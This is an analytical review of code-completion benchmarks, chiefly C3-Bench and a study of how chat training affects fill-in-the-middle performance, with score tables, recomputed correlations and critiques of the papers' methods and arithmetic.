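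Unit tests determine pass@1 for implementation tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges whether the code follows the instructions. It considers features such as function definitions, data structures, algorithm steps and control flow, then gives a yes-or-no verdict and a reason. Its verdicts matched those of human developers 98% of the time.

If that rate held for the whole benchmark, the judge's verdict would differ from the developers' on about 26 of the 1,286 tasks for each model. Random errors on that scale would barely affect the ranking. Errors that favour a particular style of code would matter more, and the overall agreement rate can't rule them out. Model judges can be swayed by details such as names and comments that don't change what the code does. For example, a judge might mistake a breadth-first search named `DFS_get_path` for a depth-first search.

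The adherence score may also partly measure whether the code works. The researchers told the judge to consider both whether an answer follows the instruction and how well it matches the reference, so the judge might reject an answer that follows the instruction but contains a bug. On C3-Bench, models as different as o1, DeepSeek-V3 and CodeLlama-34B all had lower adherence than pass@1. On IFEvalCode, which checks correctness and adherence separately, CodeLlama-7B had higher adherence than correctness. This doesn't prove that C3-Bench mixes the two, but a weak model's low adherence there could reflect broken code more than a failure to follow instructions.

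For scope tasks, programs check the syntax tree and count the lines, so the results are consistent and don't depend on Claude's evaluation of the code.

The overall score is the plain average of the two adherence rates:

overall adherence = (implementation adherence + scope adherence) / 2

Each scope task therefore counts about 1.4 times as much as each implementation task. A model with 60% on implementation and 20% on scope gets 40% overall, although it followed the instruction in about 43% of all tasks. It would tie with a model that had the reverse scores, even though the two would be very different to work with. The separate scores are more useful than the overall score for choosing a completion model.

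The researchers also ran five models on the implementation tasks without the instructions, which lets readers calculate the gain from the instruction. C3-Bench has no matching tasks in which a model writes the whole program under the same constraint, so it can show how much an instruction changes the code in a gap, but not whether the change is smaller than it would be in an ordinary chat task.

### One model as author, judge and contestant

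Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of the ranked models, but it also helped write the alternative versions and the instructions, and it judged the answers. These roles could give it an advantage. It may interpret instructions more easily when they are in its own wording, and its answers may resemble references it helped write. As the judge, it may also give higher scores to answers in its own style.

The 98% average agreement with developers is some reassurance about the judging, though the rate could be lower for Claude's own answers. It doesn't address the other two advantages. On the tasks that Claude judged, o1 had higher adherence than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any favouritism wasn't enough to put Claude first, but it could still have moved Claude up a few places. Two easy ways to check would be to have a second model judge the same answers and to compare results on references that Claude wrote with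 results on references from other models.

Because C3-Bench draws on public benchmarks, models may have seen the original programs in training, which would make it easier to fill the gap with working code. That exposure could also make them less likely to follow the instruction, because a model that remembers the original solution may reproduce it when the instruction calls for another approach. A model with less exposure to those benchmarks might then look more obedient largely because it remembers fewer solutions.

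Every task also fits in one Python file. In a real project, an instruction like "use the existing date parser" may depend on code in another file, and the researchers list other languages and whole repositories as future work. The gaps may not be typical either. In the labyrinth example, the gap covers a complete function, which gives the model nearly as much freedom as writing one from scratch in a chat. Filling in two lines inside someone else's loop leaves much less room to follow an instruction, and is probably closer to what people do in an editor.

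### Where a base model finds the instruction

C3-Bench ranks base models such as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B alongside chat models. The base models fill the gap using FIM tokens, and the paper doesn't make clear how they receive the instruction.

The obvious place for the instruction is a comment just above the gap. That works when the gap is a whole loop, but it's awkward when the gap starts partway through a line. If the prefix ends with `if` and the model only has to supply the condition, a comment at the cursor would comment out the rest of the line, so the instruction would have to go on an earlier line. It could also go at the top of the file or before the first FIM token, where the model would have had less training in connecting it to the gap.

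The choice could change the results considerably. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* argues that ordinary FIM training treats an instruction in a comment as "background noise", no different from any other comment in the prefix. If that's right, a base model may score badly on C3-Bench because it doesn't treat the instruction as a request, even if it could easily write the code. If the researchers left the instruction out of the FIM inputs, the base models' scores would only measure how often their default code happens to satisfy it.

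The released code would settle this. According to the abstract of *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM*, the code, datasets and models will be made public, but in April 2026 the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing such files, listed no linked models or datasets. Until the exact FIM inputs are public, comparing chat models with each other on C3-Bench is safer than comparing them with base models.

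## C3-Bench: what the models scored

*C3-Bench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for more than 40 models on the benchmark it introduces. Most of the models date from 2024, though a few, such as CodeLlama, are from 2023. The newest is the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models do. Scores can change quickly between versions of the same model. GPT-4o's adherence to implementation constraints rose from 41.3% in the May 2024 version to 59.6% in the November 2024 version.

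These are some of the models that received a chat prompt for infilling:

| Model | Pass@1 | Implementation adherence | Scope adherence | Implementation adherence ÷ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 72.1% | 62.9% | 59.6% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 68.8% | 60.9% | 50.8% | 89% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 65.9% | 59.6% | 24.1% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7% | 59.5% | 7.0% | 84% |
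| o1-preview | 70.1% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 82% |
| o1-mini | 64.7% | 55.0% | 44.7% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 59.4% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 61.7% | 47.3% | 20.2% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1% | 42.2% | 22.5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, chat version | 49.8% | 28.8% | 16.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, chat version | 47.0% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 21% |
| OpenCoder-8B, chat version | 35.5% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5% |

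### Separating obedience from competence

On implementation tasks, Zhang and colleagues say they assess adherence only for answers that pass the unit tests, but they don't say whether the resulting percentage is of all tasks or only of those with passing answers. DeepSeek-V3's 47.3% could therefore mean that it wrote working code that followed the instructions in about 608 of all 1,286 tasks, or in only about 375 if the percentage is of the tasks where its code worked.

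The first reading fits the scores much better. No model's adherence is higher than its pass@1, even though pass@1 ranges from 0.2% to 72.1%. If adherence is a joint rate, it can't be higher, because code can't both work and follow the instructions more often than it works. On the second reading, a weak model could easily follow the instructions in most of its few working answers, which would put its adherence above its pass@1, and it would be odd if no weak model did.

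If adherence is a joint rate, a simple division gives the share of working answers that obey:

share of working answers that obey = implementation adherence / pass@1

The last column of the table gives the share of working completions that follow the instruction, and it changes some comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 has a higher adherence score than GPT-4o mini, but only because it writes working code more often. When GPT-4o mini's code works, it follows the instruction 86% of the time, against 77% for DeepSeek-V3. The March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 raised that share to 89%, while pass@1 fell by about two points.

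The division doesn't measure only obedience, though. Only 3% of the working answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's chat version followed the instructions. A model that ignored the instructions should score higher than that, since its usual approach would sometimes match the one requested, so something else probably went wrong. The chat version's answers had an edit similarity to the references of 12.4, compared with 38.3 for the base version. It may have surrounded the right code with a lot of extra text, and the judge, which compares each answer with the reference, may have rejected it for that reason.

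### Following the method but not the scope

Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1 score similarly on implementation constraints, at 59.5% and 62.9%, but on scope constraints they score 7.0% and 59.6%. Either model would usually write a while loop if a programmer asked for one, but Gemini would usually write the wrong amount of code if asked for only the loop.

Models with the same score on a chat leaderboard can score very differently on C3-Bench. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1-preview both scored 86.58 on Scale AI's ranking of instruction-following in chat, but on C3-Bench's scope tasks, o1-preview scored 48.9%, about 42 points above Gemini.

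Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' training objectives may explain the weak scope scores. Reasoning before answering could also help, because it lets a model count lines and check where the suffix starts. All three o1 models reason first and do well. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 50.8% without a separate reasoning stage, so reasoning can't be necessary.

Another possibility is that a single recurring error accounts for most of Gemini's failures. In the benchmark's energy example, the prefix already contains the first line of the loop. A model that always repeated such a line would fail almost every task of that kind, however well it understood the request. The error would have to be specific to scope tasks, since Gemini's code fits the gap well enough to pass 70.7% of the implementation tests. Reading fifty of its failures could show whether this explanation is right.

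Edit similarity barely reflects whether a model follows instructions. GPT-4 and o1-preview both score 32.2 on edit similarity in scope tasks, but GPT-4 adheres to the constraint 12.5% of the time and o1-preview 48.9%.

The overall average hides large differences between the scores for the two kinds of adherence, and some of the reported averages are wrong. Zhang and colleagues give DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's base version an average of 18.2, but its two scores, 27.1 and 4.9, average 16.0. With the correct average, the model stays second in its size group, but its lead over third place shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.2. A few other averages are off by about half a point or less.

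The chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B beats the base version by the plain average, 22.8 to 21.9, but weighting every task equally puts the base version ahead, 24.8 to 23.9.

### Base versions against chat versions

The results include ten base models and the chat models made from them. On implementation constraints, the base model scores higher in eight of the ten pairs, even though the chat models' extra training is meant to make them better at following instructions.

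| Model | Pass@1, base / chat | Implementation adherence, base / chat | Scope adherence, base / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 26.9 / 30.7 | 14.2 / 6.1 | 4.4 / 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 41.8 / 39.5 | 27.1 / 8.0 | 4.9 / 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 48.1 / 41.6 | 32.0 / 15.0 | 5.2 / 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 43.7 / 41.0 | 27.5 / 8.7 | 4.1 / 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 34.0 / 22.9 | 19.0 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
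| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 44.8 / 40.5 | 26.3 / 29.7 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 45.3 / 44.2 | 29.1 / 21.9 | 7.5 / 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.1 / 52.0 | 36.2 / 25.7 | 8.7 / 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.1 / 49.8 | 38.7 / 28.8 | 5.2 / 16.9 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 0.2 / 36.6 | 0.1 / 4.2 | 1.0 / 1.6 |

Neither exception is very convincing. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's chat version leads by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. StarCoder2-15B's base version passes 0.2% of the tests, but Zhang and colleagues report that it solves 54.4% of SAFIM, so its C3-Bench score almost certainly reflects a problem with the input or output.

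Differences in how often the models write working code explain only a small part of the base models' lead. The base and chat versions of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B write working code about equally often, but 65% of the base version's working answers follow the instructions, compared with 20% of the chat version's.

The base models filled the gap using FIM tokens, while the chat models got a chat prompt and had to return the code in a message. The difference in scores within each pair could come from the model, the format or both, so it doesn't establish that chat training makes models worse at following instructions. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* has a similar comparison with the same limitation. DeepSeek-Coder's base version scored 84.6% on one test with FIM tokens, and its chat version scored 39.4% with a chat prompt. Running the chat models with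 FIM tokens too would help separate the two causes.

On scope constraints, the chat version scores higher in six pairs, but most of the scores are so low that this count means little. With 909 tasks, a score of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Only the five Qwen pairs differ by more than two points, and the chat version scores higher in four of them.

The base models' scope scores are also suspiciously low. In a scope task, the gap is exactly as large as the code the instruction asks for, so a model could satisfy the instruction just by restoring the missing code. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reproduces 76.1% of missing lines exactly on RepoEval, but its scope adherence on C3-Bench is 5.2%. Longer gaps are harder to fill, and ordinary completion tests may trim code that runs past the end of the gap, which C3-Bench doesn't do. Even so, a drop that large suggests that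 many answers continued into the suffix, or that the checker and the FIM output were poorly matched.

### Removing the instruction

Zhang and colleagues also tested five of the models on the implementation tasks without the instructions: o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a version of the same model that they had trained for this benchmark.

Without the instruction, adherence fell substantially, while pass@1 hardly changed. For o1-preview, pass@1 rose slightly, which makes sense because the model could then use whichever method was easiest.

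This is the best evidence in the paper that instructions inside a gap have an effect. The models wrote about as much working code without the instruction as with it, so the loss of adherence must come from a change in the kind of code they wrote. If the instruction had only made the task clearer, removing it should have lowered pass@1 too. The instructions also did little harm to the code's correctness, unlike the style rules in SWE-IF's chat tests.

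The experiment included no base models, so it can't settle whether the tested models used the instructions, but the benchmark's design provides some evidence. More than half of the gaps have three instructions. If the instructions for a gap exclude each other, a model that ignores them can satisfy only one per gap. For example, if 50 of 100 gaps had three instructions and 50 had one, such a model could satisfy at most 100 of the 200 tasks.

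So a model that ignores the instructions should still satisfy them in no more than about half of its working answers. The base models other than StarCoder2 satisfy them in 53% to 67%, which suggests that they received the instructions in some form and made some use of them. This isn't proof, because some instructions may overlap, and models may find the gaps with only one instruction easier. Running the base models without the instructions would be an easy way to check.

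### Rankings on other completion tests

If C3-Bench ranked models in the same order as older completion tests, there would be little reason to use it for choosing a model. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

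Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between C3-Bench and ExecRepoBench, and another with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' chat answers and vote for the one they prefer. They also publish scores on three older tests for 17 of the models, not counting the one they trained themselves. Those scores give the following correlations with overall adherence on C3-Bench:

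| Completion test | All 17 models | 10 base models | 7 chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval (exact match) | −0.06 | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| RepoEval (exact match) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| SAFIM | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

For base models, C3-Bench measures much the same thing as ordinary completion, although the first column suggests otherwise. These models rank almost the same on C3-Bench as on CrossCodeEval or RepoEval, so their C3-Bench scores add little to what was already known about them.

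For the chat models, the correlations are close to zero, though with only seven models even a correlation of 0.7 could be chance. But some of the disagreements are large. o1 comes last of the seven on CrossCodeEval, with 26.9% exact match, and first on C3-Bench, partly because exact match rejects correct alternatives. SAFIM mostly uses unit tests, and C3-Bench takes many of its programs from SAFIM, yet the correlation for chat models is still only 0.29. Most of that disagreement comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is second on SAFIM but last on C3-Bench because of its scope score.

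### Does the chat ranking predict the ranking in a gap?

Fifteen chat models appear in both C3-Bench and IFEvalCode, a chat test that checks correctness and adherence with separate programs. This allows a rough comparison between how well models follow constraints in chat and when filling a gap in code. The table uses the adherence scores that Yang and colleagues report for English prompts and only the implementation scores from C3-Bench, because IFEvalCode has nothing comparable to C3-Bench's scope tasks.

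| Chat model | IFEvalCode adherence | Rank | C3-Bench implementation adherence | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7% | 1 | 47.3% | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.2% | 2 | 42.2% | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.7% | 3 | 28.8% | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5% | 4 | 59.6% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 5 | 60.9% | 1 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.9% | 6 | 25.7% | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.0% | 7 | 21.9% | 9 | 4 |
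| Yi-Coder-9B | 14.6% | 8 | 25.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14.4% | 9 | 29.7% | 5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 12.3% | 10.5 | 8.0% | 11 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 12.3% | 10.5 | 15.0% | 10 | 0.25 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 12.1% | 12 | 1.6% | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 11.4% | 13 | 0.7% | 15 | 4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 8.4% | 14 | 3.4% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 6.3% | 15 | 6.1% | 12 | 9 |

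The last column adds up to 76.5, so:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 76.5) / (15 × 224) ≈ 0.86

This is a high correlation, though with only 15 models the plausible range is wide, from roughly 0.62 to 0.95. IFEvalCode doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o it tested, but using C3-Bench's May 2024 version instead of the November one changes the correlation only slightly, to 0.88. C3-Bench is entirely in Python. Using only IFEvalCode's Python tasks lowers the correlation to 0.74, but there are just 103 of them, so the ranks are noisier. Using scope adherence instead of implementation adherence gives a correlation of 0.68.

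So the models that follow constraints best in chat also tend to follow them best when filling a gap in code. General ability could explain this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that benchmarks generally rank models in similar orders, and it built an index on the assumption that a single capability factor underlies the scores.

Across the same 15 models, IFEvalCode adherence correlates slightly more strongly with pass@1 (0.90) than with adherence on C3-Bench. We would expect the reverse if instruction-following were what the two tests had in common.

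A partial correlation makes the same point more directly. It estimates how closely two rankings would agree among models with equal pass@1. Call IFEvalCode adherence x, C3-Bench adherence y and C3-Bench pass@1 z:

ρ(x, y given z) = (0.863 − 0.897 × 0.904) / √((1 − 0.897²)(1 − 0.904²)) ≈ 0.28

With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.28 is not clearly different from zero. This check is slightly biased against finding a separate effect of instruction-following, because C3-Bench counts an answer as following the instruction only if the code works, so adherence depends partly on pass@1. When adherence is first divided by pass@1, its correlation with IFEvalCode is 0.83. The two benchmarks rank the models similarly, but general ability could still explain the agreement, since models that write better code may also understand instructions better.

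The top five models on IFEvalCode are within two points of each other, but their C3-Bench scores range from 28.8% to 60.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest chat score of the five and the highest C3-Bench score. A chat score can help rule out a weak model, but it is little help in choosing among strong ones.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,000 choices between pairs of completions from programmers working in their own editors. Its ranking of ten models differed from those of existing evaluations. The choices measure preference rather than instruction-following, but they suggest that a leaderboard can miss things that matter to programmers as they write code.

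### Training a model for the task

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to follow instructions when filling a gap in code, and called the result Qwen2.5-Coder-C3. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce 1,000 examples by choosing a piece of code to remove from a file and writing an instruction that the piece would satisfy. They then showed some of these examples to the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and had it produce 200,000 more from Python code on GitHub. They used a simple text-matching check to confirm that each removed piece came from its file.

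The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 200,000 examples. The training run was short, since one pass through the data takes about 195 steps at 1,024 examples per step. They then tested both models on C3-Bench with the same chat prompt they used for the ordinary chat models.

| Model | Pass@1 | Implementation adherence | Scope adherence |
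|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, base version with FIM tokens | 58.1% | 38.7% | 5.2% |
| 32B, chat version | 49.8% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| 32B, C3 version | 62.0% | 52.5% | 80.7% |
| 1.5B, base version with FIM tokens | 34.0% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| 1.5B, chat version | 22.9% | 0.7% | 8.0% |
| 1.5B, C3 version | 39.7% | 29.6% | 66.8% |

The gains on scope are so large that, after training, even the 1.5B model scores higher than o1, which had the best score (59.6%) of the models without this training. A skill that such a small model can learn so quickly is probably not very hard. Most of the other models seem either not to have learned what people mean by a request like "just the loop" or to have learned other habits that interfered.

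On implementation constraints, the 32B model scores 23.7 points higher than the chat version, but eight models without the training, including o1 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, still beat it. The 1.5B model reaches 29.6%, less than half of o1's score. A model can't follow an instruction to use a particular algorithm unless it can write that algorithm, and Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the underlying model's ability limits this part of the score.

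Dividing by pass@1 separates the 32B model's gain into two parts. In the chat version, 58% of working answers followed the instructions. If that share had stayed the same while pass@1 rose to 62.0%, adherence would have reached 35.9%, a gain of about 7 points. The remaining gain of roughly 17 points came from the share rising to 85%. The training therefore improved instruction-following as well as repairing the model's ability to fill gaps.

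The C3 version wrote working code with a chat prompt slightly more often than the base version did with FIM tokens. A model can therefore fill gaps well from a chat prompt if it has been trained on that format.

### What the training cost, and how far to trust it

A model that follows instructions but gets worse at ordinary completion would be a bad trade for many programmers, since most completions come without an instruction. Zhang and colleagues say that the 32B model stays competitive on the older tests. That is mostly fair, but there is one large exception:

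| Test | 32B, base version | 32B, C3 version |
|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval (exact match) | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| RepoEval (exact match) | 51.6% | 51.8% |
| CrossCodeLongEval (exact match) | 36.9% | 29.1% |
| SAFIM | 71.2% | 67.5% |

CrossCodeLongEval tests longer completions, including whole functions, and the C3 version scored about a fifth lower than the base version on it. On SAFIM, almost all of the loss was in library calls, which fell from 77.7% to 68.3%, while algorithm blocks and control conditions barely changed. (The paper's text gives the SAFIM average as 69.5%, but the three category scores average 67.5%.) Some of the loss could come from the switch to a chat prompt, since the base version used FIM tokens. The ordinary chat version has no scores on these tests, so it's unclear whether the C3 training made an existing loss smaller or larger.

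A more serious reason to doubt the size of the gains is that the training examples and the benchmark were produced in very similar ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the benchmark's scope instructions and the 1,000 examples that set the pattern for the training data. The chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the training data and supplied some of the benchmark's alternative solutions. The trained models may therefore have learned how these two models phrase requests and where they tend to cut a file, as well as how to follow instructions in general.

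Zhang and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of ten tokens with the benchmark. This prevents the model from memorizing long stretches of the test, but the remaining examples can still share its style, because two instructions can ask for the same kind of block in nearly the same way without sharing ten consecutive tokens.

This worry is greatest for scope adherence. Whether an answer passes can depend on a convention, such as leaving out the first line of a loop when it is already in the prefix, and 200,000 examples that follow the convention would teach it thoroughly. The fairest test would use instructions from programmers uninvolved in either dataset, on files they had split into prefix and suffix themselves. If the 1.5B model still beat o1 on casually worded instructions such as "only the loop pls", the result would be hard to dismiss.

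## The instruction-tuning tax: what chat training does to gap-filling

On C3-Bench, base models filled gaps using FIM tokens while chat models worked from a chat prompt, so the chat models' lower scores could have come from their training or from the prompt. In June 2026, Chang and colleagues gave the base and chat versions of each model the same FIM input, with no chat template, to rule out the prompt. The chat versions still scored lower, and this remaining loss is the instruction-tuning tax.

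Their study measures how well models fill gaps after chat training, not whether they follow constraints. Many of the gaps come with a docstring (a description at the top of a function) or a helpful comment, but the scores don't measure whether the code follows it. Chat training's effect on gap-filling still matters for instruction-following, because a model that writes past the end of the gap will break an instruction like "write only the loop", no matter how well it interprets the request.

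The models are four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) and three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder (2023). Newer models may behave differently, because the results depend heavily on how developers did the chat training.

### Losses in gaps, gains at the end of the code

Chang and colleagues used three infilling tests: the single-line gaps of HumanEval Infilling, the whole of SAFIM, and a new test called ClassEval-Infilling. They built the new one from 100 Python classes that people had written for an earlier benchmark, removing one line at a time from the methods (the functions inside a class) to make 2,557 gaps. They scored the answers on this test by exact match.

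They also ran two completion tests, in which the model writes from left to right with no suffix to fit. BigCodeBench-Complete has 1,140 functions to write from a docstring, and ClassEval-Completion has 396 methods with a description of what each should do. Each cell below gives the base model's score in percent, then the chat model's.

| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval-Infilling | BigCodeBench-Complete | ClassEval-Completion |
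|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.37 / 61.94 | 39.61 / 40.23 | 74.93 / 67.38 | 26.20 / 29.60 | 37.87 / 48.73 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.95 / 61.86 | 47.95 / 46.35 | 79.94 / 74.93 | 39.74 / 46.50 | 35.85 / 58.33 |
| Qwen 14B | 73.28 / 54.89 | 62.89 / 55.31 | 82.48 / 78.84 | 51.80 / 57.50 | 36.11 / 63.63 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.99 / 70.28 | 69.70 / 57.38 | 84.16 / 80.09 | 54.60 / 59.90 | 54.79 / 59.59 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 61.96 / 24.10 | 47.47 / 26.82 | 72.86 / 70.90 | 27.20 / 28.30 | 30.30 / 36.62 |
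| DeepSeek 6.7B | 67.76 / 46.95 | 60.32 / 23.57 | 78.29 / 77.51 | 38.50 / 41.10 | 47.47 / 57.82 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 67.95 / 70.57 | 64.26 / 11.02 | 79.90 / 79.47 | 47.00 / 49.40 | 56.56 / 60.35 |

The chat version scores lower in 18 of the 21 infilling comparisons and higher in all 14 completion comparisons. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* also cites several earlier studies in which chat models were worse than base models at completing code.

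On SAFIM, the loss grows with model size in both families. Qwen 32B loses 12 points, and DeepSeek 33B loses 53. On ClassEval-Infilling, Qwen's chat models lose more than DeepSeek's, dropping between 4 and 8 points compared with at most 2.

Two teams' results give a rough estimate of how much of the gap between base and chat models comes from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen 32B on SAFIM with FIM tokens and got 70.0%, almost the same as Chang and colleagues' 69.70%. They also tried three kinds of chat prompt on the chat version, and the best scored 38.5%. So the score falls by about 12 points when the chat version replaces the base version, and by another 19 when a chat prompt replaces the FIM tokens. These figures are approximate because the two teams averaged SAFIM's categories differently and may have cleaned up the answers differently. Even so, the prompt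 probably lowers this model's score at least as much as the training does.

The C3 version of Qwen 32B scored 67.5% on SAFIM with a chat prompt, a little below the base version but 29 points above the ordinary chat version's 38.5%. The C3 training therefore recovered most of the performance that the ordinary chat version had lost.

### Two exceptions on HumanEval Infilling

Qwen 1.5B's chat version beats its base version by almost 19 points on HumanEval Infilling. Chang and colleagues suggest that the small model may have memorized some of the answers, but the base version's score is a more likely explanation for the gap.

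In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the same base model a very similar test, and it reproduced 77.0% of the missing Python lines exactly. An exact copy should also pass the unit tests, so Chang and colleagues' pass rate of 43.37% looks far too low. The gap may exist because Hui and colleagues scored only the first line of each answer. If the base model often wrote the right line and then kept going, it would do well on their test and badly on Chang and colleagues'. For the larger Qwen base models, the two sets of scores are only 7 to 9 points apart.

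DeepSeek 33B's chat version is ahead by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. To check differences like this, Chang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks where both versions succeed or both fail:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of gaps that only the base model fills correctly, and c is the number that only the chat model does. If the two versions were equally good, a value above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. For DeepSeek 33B, b is 54 and c is 71, which gives only 2.0.

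On SAFIM, Qwen 7B's chat version scores only 1.6 points below its base version, but the same counts show that chat training changed the outcome for more than a fifth of the gaps. The base version fills 2,144 gaps that the chat version doesn't, and the chat version fills 1,868 that the base version doesn't, so most of the changes cancel out in the score.

### When the code doesn't stop

To find out why the models failed, Chang and colleagues sampled 50 failures per benchmark from each version of Qwen 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. Two of them sorted the failures into four categories:

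- **Extra or redundant code:** The model writes more than the gap needs, such as another branch or a new function.
- **Irrelevant text:** The model mixes explanations into the code, so it no longer runs.
- **Special tokens:** The model prints markers that should never appear in an answer.
- **Functional mismatch:** The code is valid but does the wrong thing, or it is incomplete.

Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

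On HumanEval Infilling, redundant code accounted for 10% of failures in the base version of Qwen 7B and 48% in the chat version. For DeepSeek 6.7B, the share rose from 42% to 94%. With 50 failures per sample, the margin of error is at most 14 points, so both increases are well beyond chance.

These percentages only describe the failures, and the chat versions also failed more often. Multiplying each percentage by the model's failure rate gives an estimate of how often each problem occurred across all the gaps:

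| Model and test | Redundant code, base / chat | Functional mismatch, base / chat | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, HumanEval Infilling | 3% / 18% | 23% / 20% | −9 points |
| Qwen 7B, SAFIM | 11% / 12% | 41% / 38% | −2 points |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, HumanEval Infilling | 14% / 50% | 19% / 1% | −21 points |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SAFIM | 4% / 44% | 36% / 32% | −37 points |

In the three cases with a substantial loss, redundant code increased by more than the whole loss. The chat models failed mostly because they added code that didn't belong in the gap, and they produced no more functional mismatches than the base models.

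Trimming the redundant code is unlikely to fix every answer. If it did, DeepSeek 6.7B's chat version would pass about 99% of HumanEval Infilling, which is implausible because the base version passes only 68%. Many of the answers with redundant code must also contain mistakes in the part that belongs in the gap.

ClassEval-Infilling provides more evidence that DeepSeek's main problem is failing to stop. Like HumanEval Infilling, it consists of single-line gaps in Python, but redundant code accounts for only 4% of the DeepSeek chat version's failures, compared with 94% on HumanEval Infilling. The most likely explanation is that the ClassEval scorer checks only the first line, so extra code doesn't count against the model. DeepSeek's tax almost disappears under this scoring.

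Qwen's chat models still lose 4 to 8 points on ClassEval-Infilling, so they must be choosing different lines too. Exact match can't show whether those lines are worse.

### More code and more prose

Chang and colleagues also searched all the outputs for signs of the same problems. About 1% of infilling answers from DeepSeek's base versions had a line that starts a new function or class, compared with 13% to 17% from the chat versions. They searched for Python-style definitions, so they may have missed many extra functions in SAFIM's Java, C++ and C# files. Chat models also took longer on every task, which fits with longer answers.

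The check for natural language searched for words such as "here", "because" and "this". By this measure, a quarter of the failed infilling answers from Qwen 14B's chat version contained natural language. But `this` is also a keyword in Java, C++ and C#, where it refers to the current object, so some of those matches may be ordinary code.

Their third measure, the share of an answer's tokens that look like code, has a more serious problem. For the base version of DeepSeek 6.7B, they report an average of 93.7% across all infilling answers and 4.1% across the failed ones. But the model failed on about 37% of the gaps, so the overall average would be below 70% even if every successful answer were pure code. The 4.1% also conflicts with the manual analysis, in which 90% of this model's SAFIM failures were functional mismatches and so mostly valid code. Figures like these can't support Chang and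 colleagues' conclusion that failed infilling answers often contain little code.

### What the completion gains mean

The biggest gains in completion are on ClassEval, where Qwen 7B rises from 35.85% to 58.33%. Chang and colleagues conclude that chat training makes models better at using natural-language guidance but worse at using the surrounding code.

The failures suggest that much of this gain came from leaving out irrelevant text that broke the code. The 7B and 14B base models score lower on ClassEval-Completion than the 1.5B base model, which is odd for a test of coding ability. Irrelevant text accounts for 52% of the 7B base model's sampled failures, or about a third of all its answers, compared with about 3% of the chat version's answers. Functional mismatches also fell, from 27% of answers to 18%.

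The completion and infilling tests also differ in length and scoring. In the completion test, the model writes a whole method, which is then run, while in the infilling test it writes a single line, which is compared as text. A better test of whether chat models make more use of a docstring would measure how much the instruction improves results, which this study doesn't do for either version.

### Tables that disagree

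The counts for McNemar's test also provide a way to check the scores. Subtracting b from c and dividing by the number of tasks should give the difference between the chat and base scores. This works well for SAFIM and ClassEval-Infilling, so the counts support DeepSeek's large losses on SAFIM. On HumanEval Infilling, some of the results don't match:

| Model | Change according to the scores | Change according to the counts |
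|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | −37.9 points | +5.3 points |
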